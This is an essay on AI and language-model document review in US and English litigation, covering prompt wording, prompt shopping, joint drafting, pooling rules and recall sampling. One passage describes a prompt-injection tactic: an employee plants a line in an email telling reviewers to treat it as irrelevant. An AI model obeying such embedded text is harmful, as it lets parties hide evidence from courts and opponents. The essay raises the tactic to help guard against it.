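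Both sides may also accept a vague word because each expects the model to interpret it in their favour. Similarly, contract negotiators often leave terms such as "reasonable efforts" vague on purpose because they cannot agree on anything more precise, as Arbel and Hoffman (2026) point out in *Generative Gap Filling*. A judge may not have to interpret such a term for years, if ever, whereas a model interprets the wording of a prompt immediately and applies it to a million documents. If the prompt says "competitor", the model has to decide whether that includes a distributor that also sells its own brand, and only the supplier can test the word on its files beforehand.

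### Which of the older tricks still work

In 2022, when discovery software still learned from lawyers' labels, Guha and colleagues catalogued six ways to game it. They illustrated most of them with Qualcomm's patent suit against Broadcom. Broadcom argued that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team. Qualcomm denied taking part. At trial, it emerged that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails from the group's mailing list, and later searches found thousands more relevant documents. Qualcomm had not used this kind of software, but Guha and colleagues asked how a party could have used it to hide such emails.

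| Method | With a classifier trained on labels | With a language model and a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Biased seed set | Lawyers include irrelevant emails from other mailing lists, and the software learns to reject mailing-list emails | Survives as one-sided examples, which the other side can read if it sees the prompt |
| Altered documents | Thousands of irrelevant drafts containing "JVT" teach the software to ignore the term; typos and poor scans hide single emails | Decoy drafts no longer work, because the model does not learn from the collection; poor scans and code words still hide documents |
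| Several requests in one model | 100,000 patent documents drown out 21 JVT emails during training | The training problem disappears, but a prompt can describe one request carefully and another in three words |
| Choice of stopping point | The party stops training before the software reaches a rare topic | The party stops revising the prompt once the results suit it |
| Weak validation | One overall recall figure hides failure on a small group of documents | Survives unchanged |
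| Knowledge from past cases | Frequent litigants learn which software fails on which documents | Survives, and now includes knowing how each model reads particular phrases |

Some technical weaknesses no longer apply. TAR software that kept only the 20,000 most common words could replace "JVT" with an "unknown" marker, whereas language models break rare words into pieces and can still read them. The third method was already questionable at the time, since Cormack and Grossman had reported in 2015 that continuous active learning achieved high recall on every facet of a topic in simulations. But language models have a new weakness, which is that they can mistake text inside a document for an instruction. For example, an employee who expected a lawsuit could add a line to an email saying that reviewers should treat the email as irrelevant.

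A producing party can also gain from wording that is too broad. Guha and colleagues describe a modern form of the "document dump", in which lawyers label even marginal documents responsive to hide the important ones among them. They cite a lawsuit over airline fares as a possible example. The reported estimates for the TAR process were 85% recall and 58% precision, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were responsive. With a language model, one overly broad sentence in the prompt could have the same effect. The supplier might therefore be happy to accept the buyers' wording, particularly if the buyers have few lawyers to read the results.

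Guha and colleagues concluded that abuse of TAR was possible but preventable, partly because most of the methods of abuse they described require deliberate misconduct that courts can already punish. That is less reassuring about wording, because a lawyer who proposes the word "agreement" has only read the request narrowly, whereas an employee who fills a mailbox with decoys is tampering with evidence. Guha and colleagues place much of this narrow reading in a grey area where sanctions often don't apply. One remedy they suggested for poisoned training data was a model that could find documents from a description alone, though they knew of no commercial TAR product that used one. Lawyers now have such models, and a party can tilt the search by influencing how the description is worded instead of by poisoning the data.

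### How far results move with wording and model

Some changes of wording alter the meaning of a prompt, as "agreement" does, but others affect the answer when they should make no difference. Purushothama and colleagues studied such changes after a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. They asked each of their 138 insurance questions in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no?", another "no or yes?", and others asked whether the customer was *not* covered or whether the model agreed that he was. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, at least one version changed the answer. The researchers warn that anyone with an interest in the outcome could go "prompt shopping", varying the question until the model gives the answer they want.

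The test was harsh, because some versions contained double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small and had to answer without reasoning first. Trivial changes in wording affect better models less. GPT-4 was much steadier than the others, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions for 68 of the 138 questions. The paper also describes a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it could reason, although it still did not match human judgements closely.

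Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far a person could change a study's conclusions by choosing among reasonable set-ups. They had 18 models perform 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. With five to seven prompts per task, this produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

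A researcher who picked a set-up at random would have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Someone who wanted a particular wrong answer could nearly always find a set-up that gave it. At least one set-up produced a false difference in 94.4% of the cases where there was no real one, and at least one hid the difference in 98.1% of the cases where there was. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, at least one set-up reversed its direction. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

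They also found that the style of the prompt, meaning its length and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This is consistent with the other results because it describes the average effect of a change in style, whereas a manipulator picks the most useful of dozens of set-ups. Suppose that 15% of harmless rewordings would make a model overlook one awkward email. If a supplier tries ten rewordings and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one will hide the email is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The supplier can then keep that version, and recall will look the same because only one document in 40,000 is missing.

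These percentages do not apply directly to discovery. Changing a few labels can change whether a result is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect the recall of a large search. The models were also of the GPT-4o generation, which developers have since replaced several times. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed, while a review for a lawsuit has to include such hard cases.

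The choice of model matters as well as the wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models the same 500 legal questions 20 times each, in identical wording. On some questions, the same model favoured different parties in different answers. Only 24 questions produced contradictory answers from all three models, so most of the instability was specific to one model. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a judge who read only the answer that helped one side would see nothing wrong with it.

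### Letting each side submit its own prompt

Arbel and Hoffman are more optimistic. They study contracts that don't address the point in dispute, so a court has to work out what the parties would have agreed. To test whether AI could help, they hid one clause of each of three real contracts and asked people and six language models to choose its meaning from four options. Members of the public were right 55% of the time, lawyers nearly 60% and the models 88%. On 119 further contracts, the models were right 87% of the time.

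They propose that each side in a contract dispute may submit a model's answer as evidence, with enough detail for the other side to repeat the query. It would have to disclose:

- the model and its version;
- the prompt and any system instructions, the standing orders that a model receives before the prompt;
- the settings of the run;
- the "harness", meaning how the party ran the model and what it could consult, such as the web, private deal data or earlier chats.

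In one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, a bottle maker produced extra stock because a customer had forecast high sales. The contract does not say whether a forecast is binding. The maker's lawyers might ask a model whether the customer must pay for "bottles made in reliance on its forecast", while the customer's lawyers might ask whether "an estimate" creates a duty to buy. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a judge who sees both queries can tell which describes the dispute better and whether either is loaded. The judge could also order tests of how much the answer changes with the wording, or appoint a neutral expert to run a separate query. Arbel and Hoffman also want severe penalties for fabricated outputs.

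Each side has good reason to look for slanted phrases in the other's prompt, and it can show their effect by removing them and running the query again. Arbel and Hoffman reply to an experiment in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had models judge 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes. By their calculation, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of rewordings in two of the disputes and at most 9% in a third. In the other two, its verdicts split almost evenly. They add that human readers disagree with one another at least as much as models do.

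But disputes like the last two are the most likely to reach a judge because, as Arbel and Hoffman observe, parties tend to settle cases with predictable outcomes. Stable answers to easy questions are therefore only limited reassurance. For 145 further contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked models whether one party should win and then, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers agreed about 85% of the time, so in roughly one case in seven the result depended on which party the question named. Disagreement among human experts is also harder to exploit than variation in models' answers. A party can look for a friendly expert, but it cannot consult a hundred in an afternoon and disclose only the most favourable opinion.

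A judge who compares two final prompts will not see that kind of selection. The disclosure list covers the query a party submits but not the ones it ran and discarded. Baumann and colleagues warn that a manipulated analysis is practically impossible to tell from an honest one afterwards, since every set-up looks defensible. Agreement among several models does not help much either. In the test on 119 contracts, all six models failed on the same five contracts, and accuracy fell to about 60% where the hidden clause departed from the usual legal or commercial rule.

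The proposal is weaker still for document review. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that prompt disclosure largely enforces itself in a contract dispute, where both sides hold the contract and can run competing queries on it, but not in general litigation. The buyers can read the supplier's prompt and object to the word "agreement", but they cannot run a rival prompt on a million documents they do not have. Adversarial argument is therefore a good way to expose a narrow definition, a broad exclusion or a slanted rule for doubtful cases, but someone has to run the prompt to find out that a harmless-looking sentence makes the model overlook a particular kind of email.

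### Testing the text before the full run

A rewording test measures how much the result depends on phrasing. The two sides first agree on, say, five rewordings of the prompt that both accept as equivalent. One might put the exclusions first, and another might ask which documents are non-responsive. The supplier runs the original prompt three times on a random sample of 2,000 documents to see how much the results vary without any rewording, and then runs each of the five rewordings once. Suppose 20 documents change category between the identical runs and another 70 change only when the wording does. At that rate, about 35,000 documents in the full collection would change category with the wording, nearly as many as are responsive. The lawyers can read the 70, find the phrase that caused the changes and define it more exactly. The test requires 16,000 readings by the model, less than 2% of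 the work of the full review.

To test differences in meaning, the supplier can run both sides' prompts on the same sample. With the figures above, its own prompt would select about 22 of the 2,000 documents and the buyers' about 164. The prompts would give different results for roughly 140 documents, of which about 26 would be messages that pass on a competitor's unpublished prices. The rest would be press cuttings, analysts' reports and similar material. The two sides can argue about those documents much more easily than about the word "agreement" in the abstract, and they may find that they want different wording from what either proposed. They would still have to decide how to combine the two prompts. The comparison also cannot reveal documents that both prompts miss, which the parties could find only by sampling the null set.

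The buyers can partly fill that gap without seeing the supplier's files. Guha and colleagues suggest testing discovery software on ready-made collections of documents. The buyers could write 50 emails of the kinds they fear the model will miss, such as a dinner booking with a rival or a message to "hold steady", and run the disclosed prompt on them. If the model rejects most of the dinner bookings, the prompt needs another sentence to cover them. A random sample of 2,000 real documents would contain only about 80 responsive ones and would probably miss the few that could decide the case.

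The parties should then settle the wording before anyone sees the results of the full run. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings in advance and report the results of every registered set-up, so that they can't choose a favourite afterwards. Lawyers cannot follow this advice exactly, because they have to see some results to write a decent prompt. But they can draft the prompt on one sample, lodge the final text with the court or a discovery master, and measure the prompt's performance on a fresh sample.

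The parties should also agree on which model to use. Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice-of-model" clause in the original contract, naming the system and how to query it before any dispute arises. Under the rule they favour, a clause that names a model without a version would also cover its successors. That would be a mistake for a prompt the two sides have tested word by word, because the next version may respond differently to the same words. The parties would do better to name the exact version and agree to repeat the tests if the developer withdraws it.

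## Combining two sides' instructions

Once the buyers and the supplier have tested both prompts on the same sample, they know which documents they disagree about, but they still need a single result. They can merge the two prompts before the full run, or run both and merge the results. Each side will write its instructions to suit the merging rule, so the rule affects both what the sides ask for and what the buyers receive.

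### Agreeing on one text

Under joint drafting with a veto, no sentence enters the prompt until both sides accept it. How fair this is depends largely on what happens if they never agree. In US discovery, the producing party then usually goes back to its own method, so the supplier loses little by refusing. It can open with the word "agreement", concede slowly and wait for the court's deadline. The buyers would be worse off without a deal, so they have to give up clauses they care about. A veto works better when deadlock is bad for both sides, for example if the dispute then goes to a discovery master who can charge the costs to the less reasonable side.

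A neutral drafter, such as a discovery master with technical help, can finish the text even if the parties never agree on it. They may still disagree about whom to appoint, so the court needs the power to choose. Each side will probably ask for more than it really wants, because a drafter who knows little about the supplier's business will be tempted to settle halfway between their requests. That ignorance also limits the prompt, since an outsider may not know, for example, that the supplier's sales staff refer to a rival by the name of its home town.

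A judge could instead require a complete draft from each side and adopt one of them unchanged. Baseball arbitrators use this method, called final-offer arbitration, to settle salary disputes. It always produces a text, and it gives both sides a reason to be moderate. Suppose the buyers value their ideal prompt at 100, a moderate prompt at 70 and the supplier's prompt at 10. They estimate a 20% chance that the judge would adopt the ideal prompt if they submitted it, and a 60% chance for the moderate one. Submitting the ideal prompt is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 to them, and submitting the moderate one 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46.

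The judge might reward a draft that only looks moderate, since a short exclusion can remove thousands of documents. The judge should therefore see what each draft selects from the sample. Even so, a judge who must adopt one draft unchanged cannot repair it. In the earlier example, both prompts miss the same 18,000 responsive documents, so choosing either one would leave them out. Choosing clause by clause would allow repairs, but each side might then add extreme clauses just so it can concede them later.

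### Running both prompts and pooling the results

If each side's prompt is run separately, the two sides don't have to agree on a common text. In the price-fixing example, the supplier's prompt selects 11,000 documents and the buyers' prompt selects 82,000. If the larger set includes all of the smaller one, giving the buyers every document that either prompt selects means the supplier's prompt has no effect. The buyers' prompt has no effect if they receive only the documents that both prompts select. Either rule avoids deadlock but in effect lets one side decide alone. The buyers would respond to the first rule by asking for nearly everything, and the supplier would respond to the second with the narrowest prompt it could defend.

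A quota would discourage overly broad prompts. If the buyers could receive only the 40,000 documents that score highest in their own run, every press cutting would take a place that could have gone to an email about a competitor's unpublished prices. The supplier will argue for a small quota, and the judge may have to set the number.

The supplier could also hand over the 11,000 undisputed documents immediately and leave the other 71,000 to a neutral reviewer. Reading all 71,000 would take about 1,200 to 1,400 hours at 50 to 60 documents an hour. It would be more practical for the reviewer to read a sample and rule on whole types of document, such as press cuttings or messages that pass on a rival's prices.

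### The single joint expert in England

English courts already let opponents instruct the same expert. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the Civil Procedure Rules on expert evidence, a court can order both sides to use a single joint expert on an issue. If the parties cannot agree on a person, rule 35.7 allows the court to choose one from a list they have prepared or decide how else to select one. Rule 35.8 lets each side instruct the expert, but it must send the other side a copy of its instructions at the same time. The expert's report must then state the substance of all material instructions, and these are not privileged. English litigants therefore have much less room to keep an expert's instructions secret than US lawyers have claimed for their prompts.

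Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), opposing parties who share an expert should first try to agree on joint instructions, including which documents the expert will see and what the expert should assume. If they can't agree, they should try to identify the points in dispute, and each may send its own instructions. If a party sends none, the expert can set a deadline, normally with at least seven days' notice, and then begin without them. The expert should not meet one side alone unless every party has agreed in writing or the court has ordered it.

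Two sides that give conflicting instructions still get one report, but it may contain more than one set of opinions. Suppose a homeowner and an insurer disagree about whether a roof was already leaking before a storm. A surveyor can estimate the storm damage under each assumption and leave the court to decide which is true. An AI review could do the same by labeling each document twice, once under each side's definition. The judge would then need to rule only on the documents whose labels differ.

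The precedent is limited because joint experts are the norm only in England's small claims and fast-track cases, which are simpler and lower in value. In larger cases each side may still want its own expert. A human expert also owes the court a duty that overrides any duty to the parties, can ask the judge for directions and can answer written questions about the report. A language model, however, will not reliably stop and ask when two instructions conflict.

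Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. In one task, a chief executive might order staff to stop developing a new model while an engineer asked to continue. The assistant had to apply a ranking of authority and list the requests it would accept. Models followed instructions much less well when users' requests conflicted. Yang and colleagues argue that a model needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and that without one it may favour assertive wording or the role that appears most often. If opposing lawyers pasted their instructions into one prompt, each would have a reason to write longer and more forceful text. Two separate labels avoid this because the model never has to choose between the lawyers.

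### One search or two: the Brady simulations

*AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares combined and separate searches in a criminal setting. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had violated due process by hiding another man's confession from a murder defendant. Prosecutors must therefore disclose Brady evidence, which is material evidence in their possession that points towards innocence or undermines their own witnesses. A prosecutor who searches seized emails with TAR software has to look for documents that help the prosecution and documents that help the defence.

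Incriminating emails often resemble one another because they share names, dates and code words. Brady documents, which help the defense, may have nothing in common, since one might support an alibi, another reveal a witness's grudge and another point to a third person's guilt. To study this difference, Hartline and colleagues represented artificial documents as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. Most of their datasets contained 500 incriminating documents, 100 Brady documents and 1,000 irrelevant ones, but another had only 10 Brady documents and 1,090 irrelevant ones. The software used continuous active learning, in most runs with a linear classifier, which separates relevant from irrelevant documents with a straight line.

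| Brady documents | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100, easy to separate | One run, with Brady documents labelled irrelevant | Misses the Brady documents |
| 100, easy to separate | One run, with both kinds labelled relevant | Finds both kinds, but Brady documents more slowly |
| 10, easy to separate | One run, with both kinds labelled relevant | Never finds the Brady documents |
| 10, easy to separate | Two separate runs | Finds them soon after random selection turns up the first |
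| 100, no single line separates both kinds from the rest | One run, with both kinds labelled relevant | Finds the incriminating documents well before the Brady ones, after many irrelevant ones |
| 100, no single line separates both kinds from the rest | Two separate runs | Finds both kinds about equally well |
| 100, scattered in three groups | Two separate runs | Misses some unless people read many irrelevant documents |

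Marking Brady documents irrelevant did the most damage, even on the easiest data, because each one taught the software to avoid similar documents. Labelling both Brady and incriminating documents as relevant in one run fixed this only when Brady documents were common enough to appear early. When there were 10 among 1,600, the software learned to recognise incriminating documents and kept searching for more of them. When those ran out, a person might stop the search too soon.

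A separate run has its own stopping point, but it still needs a first example. A random batch of 100 documents would include at least one of the 10 Brady documents only about 48% of the time. If the prosecutor knew about an alibi, a keyword search for it would be a better start.

Hartline and colleagues also tested multicalibration, which repeatedly divides the documents into groups and estimates what share of each group is relevant. Unlike a linear classifier, it can follow several dissimilar clusters in one run. It found the Brady documents in both harder datasets, but people had to read many irrelevant documents when no single line could separate the two relevant kinds from the rest. With the scattered groups, progress on Brady documents stalled for a while, so a reviewer could have stopped too early. Support vector machines, a common and more flexible kind of classifier, did about as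 well on the harder data as the linear classifier did on the easy data.

Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend that prosecutors run separate searches, or at least label Brady documents as relevant if the law forbids a second search. But the simulations used no real case files or commercial software, so they show that a combined search can hide evidence, but not how often it does. Hartline and colleagues expect unlabelled and rare documents to remain a problem in most uses of continuous active learning. They are less certain about the other difficulties, because a modern classifier might separate the documents in a real case well enough that a second search would add little.

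The results apply only partly to prompted language models, because these do not learn from a batch of labels. Separate prompts would still give each topic a full description and its own recall figure. The buyers, for example, could run one search for contacts with competitors and another for the pricing decisions that followed.

The simulations also assume that the reviewer recognises Brady evidence on sight, but a prosecutor who does not know the defence's theory may overlook it. Hartline and colleagues cite Jennifer Mason McAward's study of 386 court rulings, which found that 42% of Brady violations were unintentional. The risk of oversight is a good reason to let the defence write the second set of instructions, although Hartline and colleagues leave both searches to the prosecutor.

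### Betting on what the documents will show

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two parties who build a machine to act for both. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no change to it would benefit one party without making the other worse off. Critch proved that giving each party's interests a fixed weight and maximising the weighted total is inadequate when the parties hold different beliefs about what the machine will observe.

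Before the machine observes anything, a Pareto optimal policy maximises

w₁ × (party 1's expected benefit) + w₂ × (party 2's expected benefit),

where each party calculates its benefit using its own beliefs. Each expected benefit is an average over everything the machine might observe, and the party's own probabilities determine how much each observation counts. Once the machine has made a particular observation, only that part of each average still matters. The weight on each party's interests therefore becomes its starting weight multiplied by the probability that it gave to the observation.

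Suppose the buyers and the supplier start with equal weights of 0.5. The buyers assign a probability of 0.8 to a first sample containing code words for competitors, and the supplier assigns 0.2. The sample does contain them, so the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the buyers and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the supplier, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. A second finding with the same probabilities would change the weights to about 94% and 6%.

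The parties accept this shift beforehand because each expects to gain from it. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from an even split and more than any machine with fixed weights can give them both.

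The buyers and the supplier could make a similar bet about doubtful documents. If the first sample contains code words, they will instruct the AI to mark doubtful documents responsive, and if not, to mark them non-responsive. Two sides that cannot agree on a rule might agree on this bet, since each expects to win.

But the supplier can read its own files before it bets. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, and he acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one party has private information. If the supplier readily accepts the bet, the buyers should suspect that it already knows the answer. The bet is fairer when it concerns something neither side has looked at, such as the contents of old backup tapes that the supplier hasn't restored yet.

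The rule does not specify the parties' starting weights, and even a policy that ignores one side completely can be Pareto optimal. Critch notes that the result must also be better for each party than walking away, and that parties may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

### Why honest instructions are hard to secure

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and learns what they want by watching them act. It applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s to cases where people care mainly about what the robot does later. In those cases, unless a rule involves chance, allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose the outcome, someone's best strategy can depend on what the others do. The pooling rules above let one person choose. Final-offer arbitration leaves the judge only two options,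 but each side drafts its offer strategically beforehand.

Choosing one side's instructions at random does not help much. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers random dictatorship, a rule in which chance picks the person whose preferences count. If a court tossed a coin to choose between the two sides' complete prompts, neither side would gain by misstating what it wanted, but each would submit its most one-sided prompt.

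In a small simulated world, Fickinger and colleagues calculated how one person should act to influence the robot. Acting naturally was best when the other person had similar preferences, but when their preferences conflicted, it was better to take a route the person would not otherwise have chosen. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), describes the usual tactic as exaggeration. For example, suppose the AI tool scores documents from 0 to 100 and the parties average their preferred cut-offs. The buyers want 40 and the supplier wants 80, so honest answers give 60. The buyers can bring the average down to 40 by submitting 0. The supplier's best reply is to submit 100, which moves the cut-off to 50.

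According to the second paper, Gibbard's theorem need not hold when each party has one ideal point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point. If the parties are setting a single number, the court could therefore ask a neutral expert for a third cut-off and take the middle one. If the expert proposed 55, the result would be 55, and the buyers could not lower it by submitting 0 instead of 40. This would not work for a definition in prose, because definitions can differ in too many ways for anyone to identify the middle one.

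Another remedy is to make exaggeration hurt the side that exaggerates. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues showed that people act honestly under any rule if they care enough about the direct consequences of their own actions. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from one third to one ninth when each voter also had to live with the option they voted for. The quota on the buyers' documents works in a similar way. The court could also apply one definition to both sides' files, though that would do little to restrain buyers who hold few documents.

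### How far the theory applies to prose

Critch's rule needs numerical weights, which a prompt doesn't have. The parties could tell a language model to give the buyers' definition 80% of the influence, but they couldn't check that it did. Yang and colleagues also use weights in their model of several users, but they tested fixed rules, such as a strict ranking of authority, and left more general trade-offs to future work. In document review, the parties could apply weights to things they can count. For example, with an 80:20 split and room for 40,000 documents, the buyers' run could fill 32,000 places and the supplier's 8,000.

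Weights are also unsuitable for some disputes. The buyers have a legal right to responsive documents, and a compromise that satisfies both sides could still leave out documents the law requires. A judge should settle what the request covers, and the parties can then bargain over things like cut-offs and quotas. Gibbard's theorem applies to prose more directly than Critch's rule does, because it concerns how a procedure turns submissions, whether votes or paragraphs, into an outcome.

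Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, deals with free text itself. Advisers write reports, an organisation uses them to make a decision, and it later pays each adviser according to how good the advice was. Della Penna's central principle is that a report may influence the decision but "must not write its own answer key". Honest advice is each adviser's best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is what the adviser gains by being honest under a fair evaluation, and D is what the adviser could gain by swaying the decision. L measures how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation, and ε measures how much the adviser's report can influence that evaluation.

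In a lawsuit, D could be the value of the whole case, and nobody pays the parties for writing an honest prompt, so the condition gives no assurance about either side. A neutral drafter with no stake in the case has a D close to zero, which is a strong reason to appoint one when the parties cannot agree. The drafter should not also evaluate how well the prompt works, and neither side's lawyers should label the sample a judge uses to compare their drafts.

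## Sampling what the system left out

When the AI has finished, the buyers in the price-fixing case receive the documents it selected and must decide whether to believe that the rest contain little they should have received. In the running example, the rest (the null set) is 950,000 documents, which the buyers are not allowed to see and could not afford to review. A random sample can show roughly how many of them are responsive, provided that it is drawn from the right set of documents and that the people who label it interpret "responsive" fairly.

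### How many documents to read

Suppose a share p of the null set is responsive and someone reads n documents picked at random. The share in the sample will differ a little from p each time, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of the true figure. To get a margin of 2 percentage points, the parties set

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.02, which gives n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.02².

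Nobody knows p yet, so they use the worst case, 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. This gives a sample of 2,401 documents, which is the "about 2,400" that the Cerebras protocol requires.

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the null set. A sample of 2,401 documents works about as well for a null set of 95 million as for one of 950,000, and one lawyer can read it in 40 to 48 hours at the usual 50 to 60 documents an hour.

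Elusion in the running example is only about 0.8%, so a margin of 2 points is larger than the rate being measured. A sample of 2,401 documents would contain about 20 responsive ones. At 95% confidence, that count is consistent with about 4,800 to 12,200 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 72% to 87%. A sample of 385, the size many TAR reviews use, would contain about three responsive documents, and recall could be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

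### From elusion to recall

The buyers care about recall, which follows from elusion if they also know how many responsive documents the search found and how large the null set is:

recall = found ÷ (found + elusion rate × size of null set).

In the running example, recall is 32,000 ÷ (32,000 + 8,000), or 80%. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of reading 3% elusion as 97% recall, because the two rates have different denominators. In their example, a search with 5% elusion has a recall of only 55%.

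The 3% limit in the Cerebras protocol shows how much this matters. Here is what the same limit permits in two collections of a million documents:

| | 40,000 responsive, 30,000 marked | 300,000 responsive, 300,000 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Null set | 970,000 | 700,000 |
| Missed at 3% elusion | 29,100 | 21,000 |
| Found | 10,900 | 279,000 |
| Recall | 27% | 93% |

A limit that is reasonable for the second collection is almost worthless for the first.

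The parties would do better to agree on a recall target and calculate the highest elusion rate that would meet it. They first sample the whole collection to estimate how many responsive documents it holds. In the running example, a sample of 2,401 documents would include about 96 responsive ones, which puts the total between roughly 32,000 and 48,000. If they settle on an estimate of 40,000 and want 80% recall, the AI can miss up to 8,000, so elusion in a null set of 950,000 must stay below about 0.84%.

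### Sampling the wrong pile

The formula also requires a correct count of the responsive documents found, which an elusion test does not check. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an example with 5 million documents. Reviewers working with TAR software read 1 million of them and mark 250,000 responsive and 750,000 not. A sample of the 4 million unread documents suggests that 80,000 are responsive, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But suppose samples of the reviewed documents show that only 225,000 of the 250,000 were actually responsive, and that 300,000 of the 750,000 rejected documents were responsive too. Recall is then 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

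Forrest's numbers are hypothetical, but he also cites a 2024 comparison, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, that used a real review of 169,000 documents. In the worst case he reports, the elusion method estimated recall at 91%, while a sample of all the groups estimated it at 55%. Judges in two large sets of lawsuits, one over insulin prices and one over assaults on Uber passengers, rejected elusion-only tests and required samples from all three groups. Where a language model makes the final decisions, there may be no group of documents that people read and rejected. But if the supplier's lawyers remove documents that the model selected, those documents need to be sampled too.

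The usual test also ignores documents removed by pre-culling, which is how the supplier in the earlier example could report 80% recall when the true figure was 60%. ACEDS points out that the losses multiply. If search terms keep half the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. When a review combines several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample across the full collection, and the simplest way to get one is to draw it before anyone applies a search term. The parties can also sample the discarded documents separately, as the Cerebras protocol allows, or try new search terms on them. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), running one more search term on the null set cast doubt on an elusion test.

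Files that the AI cannot read also need their own sample, because a general sample may include too few of them. If the supplier holds 20,000 spreadsheets, a sample of 2,401 from the whole million would include only about 48. Reading 300 spreadsheets chosen at random would be more useful. If just 1% of the spreadsheets are responsive, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

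Even a sample from the right pile can mislead if the parties reduce it to one percentage. Guha and colleagues imagine a company with 800 responsive technical reports and 200 responsive emails, whose software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, but recall for emails is only 25%. Similarly, in its antitrust suit against Apple, Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatic email, so Apple could report more than 75% recall while finding only 57% of everything else. Guha and colleagues suggest reporting recall separately for each kind of document, but they acknowledge that this doesn't work when a group contains too few responsive documents to measure.

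### Who labels the sample

Suppose the supplier has used its "agreement" prompt, which finds 9,000 of the 40,000 responsive documents and leaves 31,000 in a null set of 989,000. A sample of 2,401 from the null set will contain about 75 of them. If the supplier's lawyers label the sample using the same narrow definition, they will reject all 75 and report 0% elusion and 100% recall. The buyers' lawyers would label the same sample and report 3.1% elusion and 22.5% recall. Both teams may be honest. This is the most serious weakness of sampling as parties usually practise it, and a larger sample does not fix it.

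Letting the buyers label the sample would solve this problem, but they would see more than 2,300 documents unrelated to the case. The supplier can reduce the harm by removing privileged documents and limiting access to the buyers' lawyers. If the supplier still objects, a neutral reviewer can label the sample and show the buyers only the mistakes. Guha and colleagues recommend that opponents at least inspect the responsive documents that the search missed, and they note that the US Justice Department already asks for this in antitrust cases. This inspection protects the buyers less than it seems to if the supplier's lawyers decide what counts as a mistake.

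A better arrangement is for each side, or a neutral it chooses, to label the whole sample separately. The discovery master then rules on the documents where the labels differ. In the example above, that would be about 75 documents, and the master could see from them how the two definitions differ.

Labelling should also be blind. A lawyer who knows that the AI has rejected every document in the pile will tend to agree with it, and Forrest lists this among the reasons elusion tests make a search look better than it is. Mixing in several hundred documents that the AI marked responsive, and hiding its verdicts, removes the temptation to agree with it but doesn't correct a reader's narrow definition of responsiveness.

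### A few decisive documents

If one decisive email is among the 950,000 rejected documents, a sample of 2,401 has a 0.25% chance of including it. If there are 20 such emails, the chance of including at least one is about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, someone would have to read about 132,000 documents.

The buyers can improve these odds if they know where to look. Suppose the three executives who met the competitors have 10,000 documents in their files, and all 20 emails are among them. A sample of about 1,400 of those documents has a 95% chance of including at least one of the emails. The lawyer who reads that email must also recognise that it is important, which is another reason to have the buyers or a neutral party help with the labelling.

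In *FOMO* ("fear of missing out"), Roitblat (2020) argues that lawyers worry too much about what a search has missed. They want the information in the documents rather than the documents themselves. If many documents record the same fact, a search that finds 80% of the documents may still find all the facts.

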